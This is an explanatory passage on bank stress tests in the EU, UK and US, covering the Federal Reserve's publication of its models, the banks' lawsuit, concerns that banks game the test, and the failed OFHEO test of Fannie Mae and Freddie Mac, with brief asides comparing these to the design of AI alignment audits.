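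The ECB's *2025 stress test of euro area banks* (2025) shows how much supervisors' checks can change the result. It covers 51 banks from the EU-wide test and 45 smaller banks that took a parallel test with the same scenario and a slightly simpler method. On the banks' first figures, the combined CET1 ratio of all 96 would have fallen by 3.08 percentage points. After the supervisors' checks, it fell by 3.96 points. The difference is worth roughly €80 billion of capital and makes up more than a fifth of the final fall.

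That does not show the banks were cheating, since some corrections dealt with poor data or weak models. But the corrections did not cancel out, as random errors would tend to. In 2025 the ECB also visited selected banks during the test to examine submissions it thought insufficiently prudent. Poor work on the test counts against a bank when supervisors assess its governance, and in serious and persistent cases it can lead to higher capital requirements or sanctions.

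Supervisors can challenge a bank in this way because they see every bank's figures, while each bank sees only its own until publication. If AI developers ran a common audit with their own judge models, the checker would likewise need to see every company's results.

### A test without a pass mark

No bank can formally fail the EU-wide test, because it has no hurdle rate, a capital ratio that a bank must stay above in the scenario. Supervisors use the results in the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process, their annual assessment of a bank's business model, governance, capital and liquidity.

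That review can produce two kinds of capital demand. A Pillar 2 requirement is binding and covers risks that the general minimum misses. Pillar 2 guidance is the extra capital that the supervisor expects a bank to hold above all its binding requirements, so that it could absorb the losses in a severe scenario. The stress test mainly determines the guidance. A bank that falls below the guidance can expect difficult conversations with its supervisor, but it would face automatic limits on dividends only if it also used the buffers beneath.

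The ECB sets the guidance in two steps. It first sorts banks into buckets according to how far their CET1 ratios fall at the worst point of the adverse scenario. It calculates these ratios as if EU capital rules that phase in until 2033 already applied in full, so that a scheduled rule change does not raise a bank's guidance. Each bucket has a guidance range. The team that supervises the bank then picks a figure, normally within that range, after considering, for example, whether the bank has sold risky assets since the test began.

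The guidance ranges of neighbouring buckets overlap. In an invented example, one bucket covers falls of 3 to 4.5 points and carries guidance of 1 to 2 per cent, while the next covers larger falls and carries guidance of 1.5 to 2.5 per cent. A bank whose ratio fell by 4.4 points and another whose ratio fell by 4.6 could both receive guidance of 1.75 per cent. Under the American formula, the second bank would have to hold 0.2 points more capital than the first if both were above the floor and paid the same dividends.

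The European approach gives banks less reason to fight over every hundredth of a percentage point and lets supervisors correct for errors in the test. It also makes the result harder for outsiders to follow. An investor can calculate an American bank's buffer from published figures, but not a European bank's guidance, which depends partly on a supervisor's judgement.

### The 2025 results

The 64 banks in the 2025 test held about three-quarters of EU banking assets. They lost €547 billion over the three years of the adverse scenario, and their combined CET1 ratio fell from 15.8 to 12.1 per cent. No bank dropped below its binding CET1 requirement, although one missed its leverage requirement.

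Loans accounted for €394 billion of the losses. Market losses started at €187 billion in the first year, but income from clients who keep trading in turbulent markets reduced the three-year total to €98 billion. This assumed income offset nearly half of the initial loss, so the result depends heavily on where the EBA caps it.

The banks' losses were about a tenth higher than in 2023, but their combined capital ratio fell by less, 3.7 points compared with 4.8, mainly because they entered the test earning much more, especially from interest. The American results became milder for a similar reason. In both tests, high earnings at the end of a good year make a bank look safer for the next three, though those earnings may not last. The ECB acknowledges that a different path for interest rates could leave banks with less income than the scenario assumes.

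Dividends also affect the result. In the scenario, 17 banks fell far enough into their buffers in at least one year to trigger restrictions on payouts, and the resulting cuts added 0.43 percentage points to the final combined ratio. The Federal Reserve leaves dividends on common shares out of its projected ratios, so a ratio of 12.1 per cent in the European test would not be equivalent to the same ratio in the American one.

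The ECB's wider group of 96 banks ended the test with a capital ratio of 12.0 per cent. Four of them missed a capital or leverage requirement, with a combined shortfall of €4 billion. The smaller banks' capital ratios fell further than the large banks' (5.1 points compared with 3.8) but started much higher. The EBA publishes detailed tables for each bank in its test, whereas the ECB gives only a range for each smaller bank's lowest ratio, partly to allow for unusual business models.

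After the test, the ECB eased its Pillar 2 guidance. Total CET1 requirements and guidance for 2026 stayed at 11.2 per cent of risk-weighted assets, according to Insurance Journal's *Europe’s Banks Face ‘Unprecedentedly High’ Risk of Shocks, ECB Warns* (2025). In the same announcement, the ECB warned that benign conditions were unlikely to last.

### Checking the tests against events

Stress tests are hard to check against reality because the assumed crisis rarely happens. The baseline scenario is easier to check because it resembles what people expected to happen. The EBA compared the misconduct losses, such as fines and customer compensation, that banks projected in the 2023 baseline with their actual losses in 2023 and 2024. Banks tended to underestimate losses in the second year. Misconduct is a small part of total losses, and fines depend more on courts and regulators than on the economy,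 so the finding is weak evidence of how well banks predict loan losses. It does suggest that their projections become too optimistic further into the future.

To check whether the falls in capital ratios in its stress tests are about the right size, the ECB looked at how much those ratios changed each year from 2008 to 2023 for each EU country's banks. It used Tier 1 capital, a slightly broader measure than CET1, because the records go back further. The ratio fell in 122 cases, by more than 2 percentage points in 21 of them and by 3 points or more in eight. Across the countries' worst years, the median fall was 2.3 points, and a few countries lost around 5.

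Recent EU tests have produced falls of 3 to 5 points over three years, which the ECB considers plausible given this history. The comparison is loose because governments rescued many banks in those years and banks sold assets to protect their ratios, so the recorded falls are smaller than they would have been under the test's rules. National averages also hide the banks that failed. Even a perfect match would show only that the total was reasonable, not that the test had picked out the weak banks. That was the problem with the EU tests of 2010 and 2011, which cleared several banks that needed rescuing within months.

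### What changes in 2027

The next EU-wide test will cover 63 banks, 47 from the euro area. The EBA (2026) published the draft method in June, earlier than for any previous test, after requests from the industry. It has since released the final version, which requires 55 per cent fewer data points from banks, mainly because supervisors will reuse figures that banks already report. The test starts in January 2027, when the EBA releases the scenarios, and the results are due by the end of July.

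The earlier draft gave banks more than six months with the method before the balance-sheet date of 31 December 2026, compared with seven weeks for the final method last time. The extra time helps banks that need to build a model, and also banks that want to rearrange their holdings. Banks will not learn the scenario until January.

For the first time, banks will also estimate losses from climate risks, such as floods and the cost of moving away from fossil fuels. The EBA keeps these estimates in a separate module that does not affect the main results. The draft also changes how the test treats the risk that trading partners default. In 2025, every bank in that part of the test had to assume that three of its most vulnerable counterparties would default. In 2027, the number will range from two to five, depending on how risky the bank's portfolio is. The results will feed into a review that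 follows new EBA guidelines, which Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA updates SREP guidelines* (2026) describes as more risk-focused and proportionate.

Between the EU-wide tests, the ECB tries other designs. In 2026 it ran a reverse stress test, in which the examiner fixes the loss and the bank has to find a crisis that would cause it. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes results of 2026 geopolitical risk reverse stress test* (2026) explains that 110 banks had to design a severe but plausible geopolitical scenario that would cut their CET1 ratio by 3 percentage points. The results can't be used to rank banks, because the loss is the same for all of them. The scenarios are useful because they can include dangers to a particular bank that no common scenario would include.

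### The Bank of England's cyclical test

The Bank of England ran its first public test of all the major UK banks together in 2014. From then until 2023, its main exercise was the annual cyclical scenario. Like the Federal Reserve's scenario, it was meant to be harsher in good times than in bad, but the Bank relied more on its own judgement of how much risk had built up than on a formula.

Unlike the EU test, the British one has a hurdle rate, which is the minimum capital requirement plus the extra capital that the most important banks must hold. The Bank of England expects every participant to stay above this rate throughout the scenario. A bank that falls below it can expect the Bank to ask for a plan to raise more capital. This last happened in 2016, according to a Bank of England speech from early 2025.

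The Bank of England uses judgement to combine the banks' projections with its own, and publishes a single set of results for each bank. The EBA's method puts limits on the banks' models in advance, whereas the Bank of England can overrule them afterwards. Its own projections let it notice when a whole group of banks has missed the same thing, which comparing the banks with each other would not reveal. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the published ratio came from the bank and how much from the Bank of England.

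The Prudential Regulation Committee, which is responsible for the safety of individual firms, considers the results when it sets a bank's own buffer. The Financial Policy Committee, which looks at the system as a whole, uses them to set the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of capital that it can increase in good times and release in bad ones. In December 2025 it kept that buffer at 2 per cent, the rate it regards as neutral.

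### From an annual test to one every other year

When the pandemic hit in 2020, the Bank dropped its usual test and made quick estimates with its own models, which left banks free to deal with the emergency. It also ran a reverse stress test to see how bad the economy would have to get before banks lost as much capital as in the 2019 scenario. In 2024 it used its own models again to test two opposite scenarios, one in which demand collapsed and interest rates fell rapidly, and another in which a supply shock pushed up inflation and interest rates. A test that needs months of work from every bank usually covers only one such scenario.

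In November 2024 the Bank announced that it would run the full exercise, now named the Bank Capital Stress Test, every other year. In the years between, it can use its own models to check the banks if it thinks this is necessary. It still runs exploratory exercises on risks that have little to do with the financial cycle, as it did for climate change in 2022, but no longer on a fixed two-year schedule.

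The main reason for the change was that the big test had stopped finding banks with too little capital. The speech presents the change as a way to learn more from a wider range of exercises while spending less. Competitiveness was another reason, and the Financial Policy Committee lists the less frequent tests among its measures to support economic growth.

A bank can change a great deal in two years. SVB's assets, for example, roughly tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. Quick checks with the Bank of England's own models should catch a fast-growing bank if the checks include it. They are weaker at finding something unusual in a bank's books that only its staff would know about, which is the main reason to ask banks for submissions.

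More frequent capital tests would not catch every kind of failure either. The speech gives the example of Credit Suisse, which passed many stress tests and then collapsed in 2023. The cause was not a lack of capital but, as with SVB, a loss of depositors' confidence.

### The 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test

The first test under the new system covered seven banking groups: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide, NatWest, Santander UK and Standard Chartered. Its scenario was a severe global supply shock in which inflation rose across the advanced economies, central banks raised interest rates, and a deep recession followed. The Bank's main test therefore combined bad loans with high rates, which the Federal Reserve's method tends to exclude.

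The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) shows that the banks' combined CET1 ratio fell from 14.5 per cent to a low of 11.0 per cent in the first year of the stress scenario, and that no bank had to strengthen its capital.

The low point was well above the minimum requirements and the buffers for systemically important banks. But most of that margin came from capital that the banks held voluntarily above what regulators required at the start, and they could pay it out to shareholders before a real crisis. A good stress test result reflects a bank's balance sheet on one day more than the rules that will apply to it afterwards.

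On the same day, the Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for the Tier 1 capital that the whole system needs from about 14 to about 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets. Its reasons included lower average risk weights and the reduced importance of some banks to the system. The stress test was therefore part of a wider argument that British banks had enough capital, and its main use that year was to support lowering the benchmark.

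### Testing the whole system

The EU-wide test assumes that a bank does nothing in a crisis except absorb losses. The ECB points out that this ignores how banks' reactions affect the economy and one another. Real banks cut lending, sell assets and ask for their money back, and these reactions can do more harm than the original shock.

In its first system-wide exploratory scenario, the Bank of England studied how firms' responses to a shock affect one another. It published the results in November 2024. The Bank gave the same market shock to a range of banks and other financial institutions, asked what they would do, and then ran a second round that took account of the first answers. For example, a pension fund might plan to raise cash by withdrawing money from an investment fund, which would then have to sell bonds. A hedge fund might plan to keep borrowing against its bonds while its bank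 planned to stop lending. Each plan looks sensible alone, and the conflict appears only when someone compares them.

The exercise tested how UK markets would behave and did not set capital requirements. It relied on what firms said they would do, which is a weakness because even honest answers can be wrong. A trader in a quiet office may misjudge what the firm would do in a panic.

The Bank launched its second system-wide exercise in December 2025, on private markets, where funds buy companies or lend to them without using a stock exchange or a public bond market. These markets have grown greatly over the past two decades and have not been through a broad recession at their present size. According to the speech, lenders other than banks now hold half of all UK corporate debt. Banks remain exposed because they lend to those lenders. A test confined to banks would show their loans to the funds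 but reveal little about what the funds would do when their own borrowers stopped paying.

The Bank of England writes the scenario in both of its main designs, the common test and the system-wide exercise. The table compares the three regimes' regular capital tests, which produce results for individual banks.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the adverse scenario** | The Federal Reserve | The ESRB with the ECB | The Bank of England |
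| **Who runs the models** | The Federal Reserve, on the banks' data | The banks, within the EBA's limits and with fixed formulas for some income; supervisors check the figures | The banks and the Bank of England, which combines the estimates |
| **How often** | Every year; smaller banks usually every other year | Every two years | Every other year since 2025 |
| **When the scenario appears** | Early February in 2026, after public comment on a draft | January 2025 for the last test, January 2027 for the next | March 2025 |
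| **What it publishes about the method** | From now on, its models for public comment every year | The full methodological note, before the balance-sheet date | Its general approach and guidance for the banks |
| **When the results appear, bank by bank** | June 2026 | August 2025; by the end of July in 2027 | December 2025 |
| **Is there a pass mark?** | No; the result feeds a formula | No | Yes, a hurdle rate |
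| **What follows** | A binding stress capital buffer, with existing buffers frozen until 2027 | Non-binding Pillar 2 guidance, set partly by judgement | A possible demand for a capital plan; the results also inform bank-specific and system-wide buffers |

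## Why did the Federal Reserve keep its models secret, and why did it publish them?

For more than a decade, the Federal Reserve published its stress scenario and each bank's projected losses but withheld the full equations that connected them. It released the equations in October 2025. By then the banks' lobby groups had sued, and a rule change that the banks had wanted had made publishing the equations a legal question rather than a policy choice.

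### Results without equations

In early 2009, investors could not tell how much the big US banks stood to lose on mortgages, so they assumed the worst. Michael Barr, now a Federal Reserve governor, worked at the Treasury at the time. His paper *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) describes how regulators tested 19 banks against a recession deeper than forecasters expected, then published the scenario, an outline of the method and each bank's result. Ten banks needed more capital, $75 billion in all, and nine raised their share from private investors within six months. The Treasury was ready to supply the rest, so regulators could publish a bad result with less fear of starting a run.

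Nobody needed the equations for this to work. Investors wanted a credible number from someone other than the banks.

From 2011, the Federal Reserve also reviewed the banks' capital plans every year, including their planned dividends and share repurchases. It could object to a plan if the projected capital was too low or if it thought the bank's planning was poor. Because the models were secret, a bank had to choose its payouts without knowing exactly how the Federal Reserve would project its losses. The large banks complained that this made them pay out less, and hold more capital, than they otherwise would have.

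The Federal Reserve gave its reasons for withholding the equations when it revised its disclosure rules in 2019. A bank that had the full model could rearrange its holdings to improve its result without becoming any safer. Banks might also crowd into the same assets, or copy the Federal Reserve's models instead of building good ones of their own. Barr compares full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". The equations are more like the marking scheme, and the scenario is closer to the questions. But a marking scheme that hardly changes from year to year is still very useful to a bank preparing for the next test, whatever the scenario.

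### The partial disclosure of 2019

Some governors wanted more openness, including Randal Quarles, the Board's vice chair for supervision from 2017 to 2021 (Hintze, 2026). In early 2019, under Quarles, the Board agreed to a compromise in which it would describe its models in more detail and publish the loss rates they projected for groups of similar loans and for sample portfolios that its staff had made up.

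A bank could now learn roughly what loss rate the model projected for its credit card customers with low credit scores in a severe recession, though it could not see the equation. For ordinary loans, this was nearly as useful as the equation. If the Federal Reserve published a loss rate of 20 per cent for one group of borrowers and 6 per cent for a safer group, a bank could make a decent guess about borrowers in between. The compromise was least helpful to banks with new or unusual products, because they could not make this kind of estimate. Those banks also had the best reason to complain, since a model common to all banks is most likely to be wrong about such products.

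Barr thinks the banks already had enough information. They received a document on the methodology every year, and the Federal Reserve explained any material change to a model and phased it in over two years.

### The 2020 rule and the legal question

The stress capital buffer, introduced in 2020, addressed several of the banks' complaints. It merged the test with the ordinary capital requirement and let banks change their dividends without waiting for the next annual review. It also ended the Federal Reserve's objections based on the quality of a bank's planning, which was left to ordinary examinations. Barr calls the change consequential because it moved the test away from supervision and towards regulation.

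US law treats bank supervision and regulation differently. A supervisor examines and judges a particular bank and presses it to improve, mostly in private, while a regulator writes rules that bind everyone they cover. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must normally publish a draft of a binding general rule, invite comments and explain its response to the important ones. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency skips these steps.

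Before 2020, the Federal Reserve could say that the models informed its judgement of a bank's plan. Since then, the models have supplied the main number in the formula for the bank's required capital. Suppose the invented bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets holds $10 billion of credit card debt, and the staff revise an equation, raising the share that defaults in the scenario from 18 to 20 per cent. The projected loss rises from $1.62 billion to $1.8 billion, and the capital the bank must hold rises by the same $180 million (ignoring taxes), even though the bank, the scenario and the published formula have not changed. The banks could argue that the equation was in effect a rule.

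The Board has a reasonable defense. It put the buffer formula through notice and comment before adopting it, and the Administrative Procedure Act treats a decision about one party differently from a general rule. Calculating one bank's buffer for one year looks much like a decision about one party. But the same equations apply to every large bank, which makes them look more like a rule, and the Board seemed reluctant to let a judge decide.

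### The lawsuit

In June 2024, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, which made federal regulators easier to sue. On 23 December, while Barr was still vice chair for supervision, the Board announced that it would soon seek comment on major changes to its stress tests, citing an "evolving legal landscape".

The banks' associations sued the next day, according to National Mortgage News' *Stress-test suit pause lets all sides fight another day*. The plaintiffs, who filed in a federal court in Ohio, were the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio groups. They told the court that the models were "adopted in secret" and produced unexplained swings in required capital, according to Banking Dive. Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted* reports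 that they wanted notice and comment on both the models and the scenarios. They did not ask the court to abolish the test.

At first the banks sought summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, by 31 October so that it could affect the next test, according to American Banker's *Banks move for speedy end to Fed stress test lawsuit*. But in May 2025 the two sides jointly asked the judge to pause the case until August, and FindKnowDo's *Federal Court Extends Stay in Lawsuit Challenging Stress Testing* records a second joint request, which the court also granted. The pause let the Federal Reserve avoid a ruling that might have disrupted the existing buffers, and the banks could still revive the case if the promised reforms disappointed them.

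Better Markets objects in *Federal Reserve Joins Banking Industry in Pausing Stress Test Lawsuit* (2025) that publishing the models and scenarios makes the test less robust, so its results will give a false sense of security.

### Averaging the results

The Board made its first formal proposal in April 2025, to average each bank's two latest results. Barr voted against it. The Board could have averaged results without publishing any equations, but the banks had complained about volatility and secrecy together, because a requirement that varies a lot is harder to accept when nobody can see why.

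Algebra shows why averaging could halve the yearly volatility of requirements, as the Board expects. Let a bank's last three results be x₁, x₂ and x₃, with x₃ the newest.

change without averaging = x₃ − x₂

change with averaging = (x₃ + x₂)/2 − (x₂ + x₁)/2 = (x₃ − x₁)/2

If the results vary randomly around a steady level, x₃ is typically as far from x₁ as from x₂, so averaging halves the yearly change. If the bank's risk is rising steadily, x₃ is twice as far from x₁ as from x₂, so averaging doesn't reduce the yearly change and only adds the lag that the Levy Economics Institute criticises.

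Averaging results across years can also slightly lower the requirement of a bank near the 2.5 per cent floor. Suppose a bank's projected fall plus dividends alternates between 2.0 and 3.4 per cent. Under the old formula, its buffer alternates between 2.5 and 3.4 per cent, an average of 2.95 per cent. Averaging the results first gives a buffer of 2.7 per cent every year.

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected more broadly to making the buffer more predictable. Banking Dive quotes her as saying that "certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide." That is true of the scenario, but less obviously true of the capital requirement, which a bank has to plan around for a year or more.

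### The October 2025 proposals

On 24 October 2025, the Board voted 6–1, with Barr dissenting, to publish its models, a new framework for designing scenarios and the draft scenarios for 2026, and to seek comments on all three. The proposed rule alone fills 98 pages of the Federal Register.

It set up a yearly timetable, which Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), a law firm that advises banks, summarises. The Federal Reserve would publish draft scenarios by 15 October, allow at least 30 days for comments, issue the final scenarios by 15 February and publish full documentation of the models by 15 May. It would also have to answer comments on any material change to a model before using the change in a test.

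Publishing a draft scenario created a new problem by giving banks time to adjust their balance sheets to it. The final 2026 scenario appeared after the balance-sheet date of 31 December 2025, but by then the draft had been public for nearly ten weeks. A bank that correctly expected few changes to the draft had time to sell assets that would do badly under it. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025), the proposal would move the balance-sheet date from 31 December to 30 September, about two weeks before the deadline for the draft. This would stop banks from adjusting to the scenario, but they could still adjust to the models, which they will have all year.

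### The case for publishing

The best argument for publication is fairness. The stress capital buffer is a legal requirement, and governments don't usually set legal requirements using formulas that those subject to them cannot read. In a Federal Reserve (2025) statement, Michelle Bowman, who became vice chair for supervision that June, presented the proposals as a matter of due process. She said the Board had known about the problems for years and should not have waited for a lawsuit to address them.

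Secrecy also weakened the one remedy that banks had, asking the Board to reconsider their buffers, because without the equations a bank had to guess where the mistake was. Morgan Stanley's request succeeded, which shows that there were mistakes to find. Other banks may have put up with similar ones because they couldn't identify them.

Outsiders may also find errors that the staff have missed. In a separate Federal Reserve (2025) statement, Governor Christopher Waller said that public feedback would help the Board improve its models and scenarios, and that openness would increase public confidence in the test's fairness. Academics as well as bankers can now check the relevant equation if they suspect that the test is too easy on commercial property.

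The banks also make an economic argument. Greg Baer, who heads the Bank Policy Institute, told Bloomberg Government that the secretive system reduced lending by producing "inaccurate, volatile and excessive" capital charges. A bank that cannot predict its capital requirement keeps spare capital in case the requirement rises, and that capital supports no new loans.

After the Federal Reserve published its models, SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's association, joined five other groups in a long comment letter that February. FindKnowDo's *Trade Groups Urge Fed to Revise Stress Test Framework* reports that the groups welcomed the chance to comment but complained that the models still relied on overly aggregated methods, which lump different kinds of business together. Barr, the test's strongest defender on the Board, also complained about lost detail. The banks and Barr could agree in public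 on this technical weakness because the models were no longer secret.

### Barr's objections

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, gives ten reasons for voting no. Several concern what banks would do with the equations. He expects them to move into assets whose risk the models underestimate, to make their balance sheets look better for the test, and to spend less on their own risk management until a model monoculture develops. He also says that the Board admits in its proposal that gaming will increase but does not estimate how much capital it will cost. This omission is serious because gaming is the rule's main known drawback.

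His other objections would matter even if no bank ever gamed the test.

Banks invent new products, and the models have to keep up. If every material change needs a draft, a comment period and a published reply, the staff will make fewer changes, and later. Barr says this ossification happened before 2008 to the official stress test of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The loss of speed may be small, since the Federal Reserve already took two years to phase in material changes. Staff time may be the bigger constraint. Barr doubts that the present staff can publish everything, answer the comments and still run the test each year.

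Banks will point out the errors that raise their capital requirements and keep quiet about the errors that lower them. Suppose a model has ten errors. Five each overstate a bank's fall in capital by 0.1 percentage points, and the other five each understate it by the same amount, so the total is exactly right. If the banks report only the first five and the Fed's staff fix them, the model will understate the fall by half a percentage point, even though every correction was justified. The invented bank would then be required to hold $2.5 billion too little capital.

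The ratchet depends on who comments. Academics and campaign groups can report errors in the other direction, and the Board's staff can look for them too. But the Board received only five comments on its 2026 scenarios, and banks have far more money at stake than other potential commenters.

Banks hold capital above their requirements, known as a management buffer, partly because they don't know what next year's requirement will be. Barr and the banks both expect this buffer to shrink once banks can calculate the requirement from the published models, and the banks count that as a benefit. A bank that holds $5 billion against an unexpected increase could then lend the money or return it to shareholders. The extra lending is welcome if the requirement is high enough without the buffer. Barr doubts that the requirement is high enough, so he sees secrecy as a source of useful extra capital. Even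 so, secrecy is an odd way to get it.

The Board published the models at the same time as it asked for comment on whether to publish them. If the comments had persuaded everyone that publication was a mistake, the Board could not have made the models secret again. Barr thinks it should have asked whether to publish them first. He acknowledges that the published details would stop mattering if the models changed materially, but under the new rules the Federal Reserve would have to publish the replacements too.

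### The $115 billion disagreement

The Board also used the October proposals to revise the models, and Barr's most concrete objection is to the size of the change. The revised models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised banks' projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, which Barr puts at roughly $115 billion of capital. The change is more than half the size of the 1.8-point fall in banks' combined ratio projected in the 2025 test.

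The mortgage model no longer lets losses vary by region. This is one of the revisions that sound minor, but it can make the model underestimate losses. Suppose two borrowers default, each owing $80,000 on a house that used to be worth $100,000. House prices fall by 10 per cent in one borrower's region and by 50 per cent in the other's. The bank recovers everything on the first loan, because the house is still worth $90,000, and loses $30,000 on the second, so the average loss is $15,000. A model that applies the national average fall of 30 per cent to both houses projects a loss of only $10,000 on each. That projection is a third too low because mortgage losses rise steeply only after a house is worth less than the loan.

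Other revisions assume that banks can exit trading positions faster, or that losses from fraud and lawsuits don't depend on the economy. Barr objects that these choices are less conservative. The test leaves out how failing banks weaken each other, and he thinks cautious assumptions elsewhere should make up for that.

The Board responds that a fourth set of changes, to the model for pre-provision net revenue (what a bank earns before it sets money aside for bad loans), largely cancels out the other three. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the new model relies partly on the banking industry's own estimates of fees and expenses, and banks would gain from making those estimates more optimistic. European supervisors face the same problem with banks' own projections. Barr also thinks that relying on industry estimates breaches the Federal Reserve's principle that its models should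 be independent of the banks.

The $115 billion is not a forecast of how much less capital banks would have to hold, because a milder projection would not lower the requirement for a bank whose buffer is already at the 2.5 per cent floor. But if Barr is right about the offset, requirements for banks above the floor would gradually fall even though no Board had voted to lower them.

### Barr's alternative

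Barr would keep the models secret by removing the reason to publish them. The Federal Reserve would still run the test and publish each bank's results, but the results would no longer set the buffer. Most banks would have a fixed buffer of 2.5 per cent. The largest trading banks, whose test results usually lead to a larger buffer, would face an additional requirement linked to their trading risks, so that total capital in the system did not fall. He argues that there would be no legal case for notice and comment if the models no longer produced a binding number. The staff could then change the models whenever they liked and run several scenarios a year.

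Barr concedes that fixed buffers would match capital to risk less closely. Suppose two lenders, neither a big trading bank, each have $200 billion of risk-weighted assets. One makes safe loans and has a stress test result of 2.5 per cent, while the other lends to shakier borrowers and has a result of 4.1 per cent. Today the riskier bank must hold $3.2 billion more capital. With fixed buffers both would have to hold the same amount, and the riskier bank would have one less reason to become safer. Barr would let the Board impose an individual requirement on a bank in exceptional cases, much as British supervisors do, but this depends on officials being willing to single out a bank and defend the decision.

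The Bank Policy Institute rejected the idea. Sarah Flowers, its head of capital advocacy, told Banking Dive that it was poor policy, inconsistent with the law and with what the Board had promised a federal court. The banks had little to gain. They would no longer have been able to see the models, and the riskier banks would have had to trust the Board not to set the new fixed requirements too high.

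Designers of a common alignment audit would face a similar choice. If a score automatically decided whether a company could release its model, the company would have a strong claim to see how the judge model calculates it. If the score only informed someone's decision, it would be easier to keep the scenarios and the judge model private, but also easier for a company to ignore the result.

### The freeze, the final rules and the end of the lawsuit

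In February 2026, the Board froze the existing buffers until 2027. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, treating the freeze as an early case of the stagnation he had predicted. Banks would keep holding capital based on old results while a new test went unused. He also opposed the 2026 scenario release because the Board had made several model changes that softened the test.

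The freeze did not obviously favour the banks. Risk.net counted 16 that might otherwise have had lower requirements, so Barr was objecting to a measure that probably kept some requirements up. That makes it harder to read his position as a simple wish for more capital, although he did want more capital too. In March he voted against three proposals on other capital rules, and Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, complained that they would lower banks' common equity when combined with the stress test changes.

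The final rules of 30 September 2026 stayed close to the proposals, and the vote was again 6–1. Averaging will not start until 2028, so that it uses only results from models the public has had a chance to criticise. 鲍 reports that Barr warned of a significantly weaker test and less resilient banks, in much the same words as eleven months earlier. Bowman replied, in effect, that openness protects the test because the public can now check whether losses and requirements reflect the risks banks take.

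The same day, the Board asked for another 60 days of comments on its model of non-interest income, which covers fees and similar earnings. The trade associations have already suggested that the model link income more accurately to related expenses, such as credit card fees to the rewards that card companies pay customers, according to 中财网's *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report of 5 December. The suggestion is reasonable, because people spend less on their cards in a recession, so the cost of rewards falls along with the fees, and a model that cuts only the fees exaggerates the damage. It is also the kind of correction that the ratchet argument predicts, because it would lower the banks' requirements.

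中财网 also reports that the associations have decided to withdraw their lawsuit because the Federal Reserve now discloses the factors, equations, variables and coefficients in its models and averages the results. The associations got most of what they asked for without a ruling on whether the law required it. If a future Board tried to make the models secret again while the buffer still depended on them, the banks could bring the same case, and a judge would have to decide the legal question both sides have avoided for two years.

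## Do banks manage to the test?

A bank manages to the test when it changes what the test measures without reducing the risk that the test is meant to reveal. This is hard to prove because a real reduction in risk can produce the same results. Suppose the model projects that the invented bank would lose 16.2 per cent of its $10 billion of credit card debt in the severe scenario. Selling half of that debt would cut the projected loss by $810 million and also make the bank safer.

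Now suppose the bank puts the $5 billion from the sale into a new kind of instalment loan. The model has little data on these loans and projects a loss of 8 per cent, or $400 million. In a real recession they would lose 20 per cent, or $1 billion. The bank's projected loss is $410 million lower than if it had kept the cards, but its true loss would be $190 million higher.

Nobody can observe the 20 per cent until a recession comes, so researchers have to compare the test results with another measure of risk, such as later defaults or market prices. Their conclusions depend heavily on which measure they choose.

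### The published test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The longest experience with a fully published stress test comes from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to support the US mortgage market. They buy home loans from lenders or guarantee investors against default, and in mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. A 1992 law gave them their own regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. Anyone with the right data had to be able to apply the test, so OFHEO printed every scenario, equation and parameter in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Its acting director told Congress in 1999 that the model could not be a black box.

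The test measured whether each company could survive ten years of a bad housing market and sharp moves in interest rates without running out of capital. It took effect in 2002, and both companies reported more capital than it required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government judged both of them insolvent and took control. The Treasury eventually put in $187.5 billion.

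Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, looked for the cause by rebuilding OFHEO's model of 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. They ran it on actual house prices and interest rates, so any error came from the equations, not the scenario. At the end of 2007 the model predicted a two-year default rate of about 0.5 per cent, but the actual rate was about 2 per cent. Over the crisis as a whole, defaults were four to five times the forecast.

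OFHEO had estimated the model's parameters from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated them, although borrowers' behaviour changed. In data from before 2000, borrowers who had put down less than 10 per cent of the price were about four times as likely to default as those who had put down more than 40 per cent, and by the end of 2008 they were 16 times as likely.

Frame and colleagues then tried two improvements. They re-estimated the model every quarter from the latest seven years of data, which halved its errors after 2006. They also added information that OFHEO had left out, including credit scores, missing proof of income, local unemployment and county-level house prices. The table shows the capital each version would have required against these mortgages under OFHEO's own scenario, as a share of the loans.

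| Version of the model | Capital needed when the government took over | When the need first exceeded the fixed minimum of 0.45% |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | 0.51% | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | 1.70% | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with added information | 3.70% | Near the end of 2007 |

The scenario was also mild. OFHEO copied the path of house prices in one southern region between 1984 and 1993. Prices there rose slightly for two and a half years, then fell 11 per cent from their peak. Loans are most likely to default in their first few years, so the early rise in prices reduced the projected defaults on new loans. In the crisis, national house prices fell by 18 per cent. With that fall and the best version of the model, the test would have shown a need of 0.67 per cent by the third quarter of 2006, two years before the collapse.

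It could hardly have given a much earlier warning, because it covered only loans the companies already had, and more than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007.

### How much of that failure was gaming?

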